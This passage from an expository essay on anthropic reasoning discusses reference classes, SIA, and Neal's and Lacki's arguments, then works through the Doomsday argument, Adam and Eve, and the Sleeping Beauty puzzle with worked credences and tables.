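The physicist Brandon Carter's evolutionary argument uses when we appeared in Earth's history as evidence about how long evolution usually takes. If your reference class contained only people who think their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, finding that your own planet is that old would give you almost no such evidence. Bostrom sees little reason to choose this class, though further research could provide one by showing that slow-evolving species have very different minds from fast-evolving ones. He also thinks Carter's biological assumptions are shaky, whichever class you use.

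Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison between reference classes and priors. Neal argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect what we think the facts are. Bostrom would say that the class expresses beliefs about our own location. But that doesn't fully answer Neal, because changing the class in Incubator also changes your credence about how a coin fell, and you can't defend that change with evidence about the coin.

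The robustness test has its own problem, which *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) shows by applying self-sampling to solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have been born. If they are all real, the chance of being you in particular is one in 10<sup>11</sup>, but if you are the only one, it is 1. An initial credence in solipsism of one in a billion therefore rises to about 99%.

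The problem is worse if you count moments instead of people. If a moment lasts 100 seconds and the average lifespan over history is ten years, each person has about three million moments. The evidence then favours, by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, the hypothesis that only your present moment exists. Lacki adds that the result passes Bostrom's test, since it holds whether your class is all observers, all vertebrates, all humans or just yourself at different times. The result fails only if the class is ℜ0 or nearly as narrow.

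Lacki also describes a solution, which is to treat solipsism as many hypotheses, one for each of the 10<sup>11</sup> people you believe in who could be the only real person. If you divide your initial credence in solipsism equally among them, the hypothesis that you are the only real person gets one part in 10<sup>11</sup>, which exactly cancels the gain. Page similarly replies that although solipsism gives your observations a higher probability, it is much more complicated than a theory in which other people are real, so it should have a much lower prior.

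I think these replies defeat the argument for solipsism, but they rely on the priors to do it. Agreement across reference classes is therefore not enough to make a conclusion scientific; the test also requires the hypotheses to have reasonable priors.

### Doing without a reference class

Neal instead conditions on the fact that someone exists with exactly your memories, however trivial, and ignores the fact that this person is you. This method doesn't need a reference class. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, suppose each black-bearded person has a one in a billion chance of having your memories. The chance that somebody has them is about two in a billion on T1 and one in a billion on T2, so your credence in T1 is 2/3. If the same assumption holds for each moment with a 2.7 K reading in the radiation case, the answer is 0.99.

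The method works only while someone with exactly your memories is unlikely to exist. In a large enough universe, such a person almost certainly exists on either theory, so your credence in T1 returns to 1/2. When discussing freak observers, Neal sets aside universes that large, warning that extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes elsewhere. But Bostrom needs a reference class for exactly those universes, so Neal does not replace it there.

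Neal also has an argument against narrow reference classes that doesn't depend on the new method. With narrow classes, two people can share everything they know and still disagree. Suppose there are ten people of type X on both theory A and theory B, but ten people of type Y on A and a hundred on B. As many people as possible are put into pairs of one X and one Y, and the partners meet. If each partner uses only their own type as a reference class, the X learns nothing from the meeting, because every X has a partner on either theory. The Y favours A by ten to one, because every Y has a partner on A but only one in ten does on B.

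With both types in one class, the two of you would agree on odds of 5.5 to one for A. Bostrom could accept the disagreement, as he accepts that the man in Incubator may disagree with his earlier self. But a change of time can't explain a disagreement between two people sharing information in the same room. If they ought to agree, the class must include everyone you would expect to reach agreement with, and it may be hard to know who they are.

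Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, doubts that "observer" is clear enough to support a reference class, and asks whether a particle detector or a pair of facing mirrors would count. Tomasik treats reference classes as a practical aid, like using other people's marriages to predict how long yours will last. You would need fewer other couples for comparison if you knew more about your own marriage.

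Tomasik instead recommends equal credence in being each of the agents you can't distinguish from yourself. With this rule, if a single multiverse contains both 2.7 K and 3.1 K regions, you can conclude that you are almost certainly in a 2.7 K region. But you can't use it to determine which of two multiverses exists if both contain someone like you, the same problem ℜ0 has. Tomasik considers also assuming that multiverses with more copies of you are more likely. In a 2015 update, Tomasik calls most of the earlier reasoning partly confused and proposes that you think of yourself as all your copies at once and use ordinary priors to decide between theories.

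The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) removes the dependence on a class more directly. As Neal shows, SIA multiplies each theory's prior by the number of observers in the class, and self-sampling then divides by the same number, which leaves the prior multiplied by the number of observers with your evidence. Any class therefore gives the same answer, provided it includes everyone who could have that evidence. In the radiation case, the odds are 990 to 10, a probability of 0.99, even with ℜ0.

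Adopting SIA makes the reference class cancel out, but it also means accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence in the more populous theory. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, suggests that we consider accepting this one strange result because doing so would give us a simple theory and avoid endless complications. Lacki finds the same kind of presumption in SIA and in self-sampling with a broad class, since the first can make us almost certain that distant observers exist and the second can make us almost certain that they don't. Bostrom uses intermediate classes to try to avoid both kinds of presumption, so he can't simply let the class cancel out.

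## Working the puzzles: Doomsday, Adam and Eve, Sleeping Beauty

In each of these three puzzles, as in Incubator, the number of observer-moments depends on which hypothesis is true. The answers therefore change with the reference class, and working through the puzzles shows the drawbacks of each choice.

### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the Doomsday argument first but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. It starts from your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births. Bostrom puts this at about 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century. Some estimates are higher, but the difference doesn't affect the reasoning below as long as your rank is under 200 billion.

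Suppose there are only two possibilities, that 200 billion humans will ever live or that 200 trillion will. Going by the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Assume that everyone has the same number of observer-moments and that all of these moments are in your reference class. Your birth rank is then one place among 200 billion or one among 200 trillion, so it is a thousand times more likely on the smaller total:

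P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98%

With a stable population of 12 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the remaining 140 billion births would take about 930 years.

Leslie stresses that the argument only shifts your credence. If you started at one in a million, you would end at about one in a thousand. In the physicist Richard Gott's version, he leaves out the prior and predicts with 95% confidence that a thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its current age. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores everything you know besides the thing's age. If you belonged to a group that was going to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you wouldn't predict Stonehenge's future from its age.

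The result also depends on assuming that everyone has the same number of moments. If the additional people in the larger total each lived ten times as long as we do, the result would rise from 98% to 99.8%. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* points out that years of life are easier to count than births, because you need only the population at each date, not the birth rate.

Bostrom compares the Doomsday argument to drawing a numbered ball from an urn. One urn holds ten balls and another holds a million. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball and find that it is number 7. You should now be 99.999% sure that you have the small urn. But after drawing the ball and before looking at it, you could have worked out how likely each number was. The Doomsday argument has no matching stage, because nobody has ever known the facts about humanity's prospects without also knowing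 roughly when they were living.

A defender of the Doomsday argument can ask you to imagine not knowing your birth rank. Bostrom tries to construct such a case by supposing that there may be a million alien species, which would leave you ignorant of your rank among all observers. The attempt fails because you would still know that you were about the 60 billionth human, so you could refuse to treat all ranks within your species as equally likely. He concludes that nobody has refuted the argument, but that its supporters haven't shown that everyone must accept its probabilities.

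The SSSA adds a more direct reply, which is to leave some future moments out of your reference class.

| Share of the additional future moments in your class | Credence that only 200 billion will live |
|---|---|
| All | 98% |
| 1% | 37% |
| None | 5% |

In the middle row, the larger total contributes about 2.2 trillion people (200 billion plus 1% of the other 199.8 trillion). That is eleven times the smaller total, so your birth rank favours the smaller total by only eleven to one.

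*Observation Selection Theory Applied* argues that you are free to exclude the observer-moments of people in the distant future from your reference class. Those people may have very different beliefs and concerns from ours, and their minds may not even run on brains like ours. Including them all is a strong assumption that rationality doesn't require. The Doomsday argument therefore has force only for people who already accept a very inclusive reference class.

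Leslie had replied that the choice of reference class may not matter much. The next few centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and he thought the people in them would still be recognisably human, so the Doomsday argument could at least warn us about those centuries. Bostrom answered that many researchers expected machines with human-level minds well before then.

Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the argument is stronger against a future with many people in states like ours, because a moderately inclusive reference class would contain them. Suppose the 95% for the larger total is split evenly between a future of people like us and a future of people very unlike us, and your reference class includes only people like us.

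| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion people | 5% | 9.5% |
| 200 trillion, all like us | 47.5% | 0.1% |
| 200 trillion, the later ones unlike us | 47.5% | 90.4% |

With this reference class, the argument implies that humanity will either end or change, with change much more likely. This is very different from Leslie's conclusion, but it is still a surprising thing to learn from your birth rank.

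### Adam and Eve

In the Doomsday argument, the prior is vague enough that a large shift may seem tolerable. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to cases where we know the ordinary probabilities well. Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve has a child, they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise no one else will ever exist. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because if Eve had a child, they would be extraordinarily early humans.

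Suppose the chance of pregnancy is 1/2 and having a child would lead to a total of 10 billion people. If all observer-moments are in one reference class, the probability of being one of the first two people is 1 without a child and 2 in 10 billion with one. Eve's credence that she will have a child falls from 1/2 to about 1 in 5 billion. More medical knowledge would not change this result, because the calculation already uses the correct chance of pregnancy.

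Leslie resists this conclusion because he thinks self-sampling works smoothly only if the future is already all but settled. Bostrom replies that we can suppose Eve's world is deterministic, and the serpent's advice still seems no more reasonable.

In a second version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which has a one in ten thousand chance of happening. If having a child would again lead to 10 billion people, Adam should be about 99.9998% sure that the deer will come. In a third version, the couple use the same trick to "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

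Bostrom argues that none of this gives Adam magical powers. Someone who knew the same facts about the world, but wasn't one of its observers, would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. If the real first humans had tried the plan, almost certainly no deer would have come. We can say this because we know that billions of people were born after them, but Adam doesn't have that information. His resolution is evidence that a deer is coming but doesn't cause it to come, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. Even if Adam has no magical powers, this reasoning still implies that he should be confident a deer will come.

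UN++ sets the problem in our own future. A world government in the year 2100 faces a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. It resolves to found enough space colonies after each burst to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. With a single possible burst and a multiplier of 1,000, the probability of the burst falls from 90% to about 0.9%. Bostrom replies that we should think it extremely unlikely that we will ever be in a position to carry out such a plan, because that would require either an amazing coincidence or an amazingly early birth rank.

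Quantum Joe, whose cloning depends on the output of a quantum device, seems to violate the principle that credence should match known chance. Bostrom answers that the principle doesn't apply because Joe has extra information, namely his place in the order of observers. The chances don't include this information because they cover facts about the world, not facts about who you are.

With the SSSA, Eve can reject the serpent's conclusion by leaving her descendants' moments out of her present reference class. The class then has the same number of members whether or not she has a child, so her credence that she will have one stays at 1/2. Similarly, Adam's credence that a deer will appear stays at one in ten thousand, and Joe's credence in a zero stays at 10%. But Eve has to exclude almost all of her descendants' moments. If just one in a million of them were in her class, her credence that she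 will have a child would be about 1 in 5,000.

There may be a reason to exclude Eve's descendants from her reference class apart from the answer this gives. In Incubator, *Observation Selection Theory* justifies separate classes on the grounds that the moments differ in what they know about the coin. Eve's descendants also know something she doesn't, that she had a child. This suggests a rule that your class should leave out anyone who can deduce the answer to your question. The rule gives Eve a probability of 1/2. It also gives 5% in the Doomsday case, since anyone born after the first 200 billion people can deduce that the smaller total is wrong.

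But the rule fails in other cases. Suppose theories A and B imply the same number of observers, but on A 999 out of every 1,000 see a ring in the sky, and on B nobody does. Seeing no ring should count heavily against A. But anyone who sees a ring can deduce that A is true, so the rule removes them from your reference class, and the absence of a ring is no longer evidence.

You could apply the rule only when the answer affects how many observers there are. This would preserve the inference about the ring, but the main reason for the restriction is that it picks out the cases with unwelcome results. Bostrom is fairly open about choosing a reference class by its results, since he says that thinking about Adam and Eve may lead a reasonable person to adopt a narrower one. If a reference class is like a prior, that is a legitimate way to choose it. Still, it means that the SSSA allows Eve to ignore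 the serpent but does not explain what is wrong with his argument.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the book's version of this puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday morning, but don't tell her what day it is until that afternoon. That evening she goes back to sleep and they toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes up?

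The philosopher Adam Elga answers 1/3. If the coin lands tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should think the two equally likely. If she learns that it is Monday, she knows the coin is still to be tossed, so she should think heads and tails equally likely. "Heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must therefore have the same probability. David Lewis answers 1/2, arguing that Beauty always knew she would wake up and so learns nothing relevant when she does. On his view, her credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

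Bostrom thinks the answer depends on Beauty's reference class and on whether there are any outsiders, meaning observer-moments other than her own during the experiment. Each period in which she is awake and has the same information counts as one moment. She has three moments if the coin lands heads (Sunday, Monday morning and Monday afternoon) and a fourth on Tuesday if it lands tails.

If Beauty's reference class contains only the awakenings she can't tell apart, every member has her evidence however the coin lands, so her credence in heads is 1/2. If the class contains all her moments, one in three has her evidence if the coin lands heads, and two in four if it lands tails. Multiplying each fraction by the coin's prior probability of 1/2 gives weights of 1/6 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads is (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/4) = 2/5.

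Now add N outsiders to each world and put them in her class. The fractions become 1/(3 + N) and 2/(4 + N), which gives

P(heads) = (4 + N) / (10 + 3N).

When N is large, the two worlds have almost the same number of moments, but the tails world has twice as many awakenings. Beauty's evidence that she is in the experiment therefore favours tails by nearly two to one. The same method determines her credence after she learns it is Monday.

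| Reference class | Heads, on waking | Heads, knowing it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Only moments she can't tell apart from her present one | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All her own moments, no outsiders | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| All her own moments and 10 outsiders in each world | 7/20 | 14/27 |
| All her own moments and very many outsiders | close to 1/3 | close to 1/2 |

Bostrom uses these results to reconcile the 1/2 and 1/3 answers. People often defend 1/3 by saying that if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. If it really is repeated, the awakenings in the other runs are outsiders, and Beauty's credence should be about 1/3. If there is only one run and her reference class contains only her possible awakenings in it, she learns nothing by waking, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

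This fits the intuitions better than it fits the philosophers' arguments. Elga's argument is about a single run and doesn't mention anyone outside it, and Lewis's 2/3 doesn't appear in the table. It also seems odd that strangers unconnected with the experiment should affect Beauty's opinion of the coin. Even without strangers, the rest of an ordinary life would have the same effect. If Beauty has 10,000 other moments and they all count, her credence on waking is 1/3 to three decimal places.

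### The hybrid model

In his 2007 paper on the puzzle, Bostrom defends a "hybrid model" in which Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. He argues for it using a variant in which, after tails, the experimenters wake her on a million more days, erasing her memory each time.

By Elga's reasoning, Beauty's credence in heads on waking is 1 in 1,000,002. By Lewis's, it is 1/2 on waking, but her credence in tails falls to 1 in 1,000,002 when she learns that it is Monday. Any ordinary update gives her an extreme credence either before or after she learns the day, because learning that it is Monday shifts the odds toward heads by a factor of about a million. Even if the shift is centered on even odds, she must start at a thousand to one for tails and end at a thousand to one for heads.

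Bostrom uses a bet to make Lewis's result look worse. On Monday, after telling Beauty the day, the experimenters offer her $1,000 if ten tosses of a fair coin all land heads, but she must pay $100,000 if any lands tails. If she loses, they will wake her on about a million more days. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand, but by Lewis's reasoning she should be 99.8% sure of getting them, which gives the bet an expected profit of $798. In the hybrid model, she uses the known chance and expects to lose about $99,900.

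The model can also explain why 1/3 is appealing. It divides each world's probability among the awakenings that occur in that world. If Beauty goes through the original experiment twice without knowing which run she is in, her credence in heads for the present run is 5/12. With many runs it approaches 1/3, because almost every likely world then contains about twice as many awakenings after tails as after heads. When she learns that it is Monday, her credence returns to 1/2.

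Katja Grace developed her objection to such disagreements as a reply to this model, but it also applies to Incubator. She calls Beauty "Amy" before Beauty learns the day and "Betty" afterwards. Amy thinks that if it is Monday, the probability of heads is 2/3. Betty knows it is Monday but puts the probability at 1/2, while agreeing that she would have had Amy's credences in Amy's place. Grace thinks they should combine their estimates, since neither has a better claim to be right about the world they share. The drug doesn't justify their disagreement, because nobody erases Beauty's memory between the two moments.

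Bostrom again appeals to the change in indexical information, but his only reason for thinking that this change should affect beliefs about the coin is that extreme results would follow if it didn't. Grace thinks the case against those results rests on a single untested intuition, which is too weak to outweigh an updating rule that works everywhere else.

She also notices that the hybrid model amounts to using the minimal reference class at both moments, which Bostrom rejects because it would make cosmology impossible. He could reply that Beauty may use a narrow class in the experiment and a wider one for cosmology, but she can have opinions about both the coin and the universe in a single waking moment, and under the SSSA each moment has only one class.

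Cosmology also makes it harder to get an answer of 1/2. Bostrom holds that an infinite universe would contain infinitely many people in exactly your state. If so, many Beauties can't tell themselves apart from this one, and some of their coins land heads and others tails, so her situation amounts to a repeated experiment. Leaving aside the difficulties of infinite worlds, the hybrid model would then put her credence in heads on waking at about 1/3, or about one in a million in the extreme version. The model therefore avoids Elga's extreme result only in a fairly small universe.

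### The rival answers in one framework

The mathematician Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, compares the answers by treating the coin and the day as two parts of one unknown. When Beauty wakes up, she has to divide her credence among "heads and Monday", "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday". Three plausible principles each restrict how she can do this:

- **Indifference:** if the coin lands tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely.
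- **Equal information:** if an outsider phones Beauty on Monday and they share everything they know, they should agree about the coin.
- **Known chance:** her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2.

Any two of these principles determine all of Beauty's credences, but no assignment of credences satisfies all three. The last row of the table shows the SSSA with all of Beauty's own moments in one reference class.

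| Principles satisfied | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, given Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference and equal information (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Indifference and known chance (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Equal information and known chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Indifference only (all Beauty's moments) | 2/5 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 4/7 |

The third row makes Beauty certain on waking that it isn't Tuesday, which almost nobody accepts. Bostrom's hybrid model uses Lewis's row when she wakes, then switches to 1/2 when she learns the day. It can respect all three principles only because she doesn't derive the second credence from the first by ordinary conditional probability. Barlow regards this kind of departure as a serious drawback. He also proves that, in experiments like this one, the principle of equal information is equivalent to giving future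 chance events their known chances. Lewis must therefore say that Beauty should have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin nobody has yet tossed will land heads.

Barlow's other main example, which he takes from the philosopher John Pittard, has four participants. The experimenters choose one of them at random as the "Waker". They wake the Waker three times during the night, each time with a different one of the others, and everyone forgets each awakening. Suppose Alice wakes up and sees Beth. By symmetry, each should think it equally likely that she or the other is the Waker, and Elga's approach gives this answer. On Barlow's version of Lewis's approach, each thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she is the Waker and a 3/4 chance that the other is, and they still disagree however much they discuss it.

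The SSSA avoids this with either of the two extreme reference classes. If Alice's class contains only moments when she sees Beth, it has one moment whichever of them is the Waker, so the two are equally likely. If it contains everyone's awakenings, it has six in either case, and the answer is again 1/2. The disagreement appears when Alice counts all of her own awakenings and nobody else's, because she has three if she is the Waker and one if Beth is. This is a good reason not to limit a reference class to the moments of one person's life, as the 2/5 answer to Sleeping Beauty does.

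Barlow accepts that Elga's approach leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher's confidence in larger universes, but thinks the problems with Lewis's approach are more immediate. The choice between them often matters less in cosmology than in the puzzles. Barlow shows that the two approaches give nearly the same prediction for the value of a physical constant an observer will see in a simplified multiverse, where each of many universes has its own independent value. They nearly agree because the differences between universes average out, so the total number of observers hardly varies. This averaging doesn't happen in Sleeping Beauty, which has only one coin toss.
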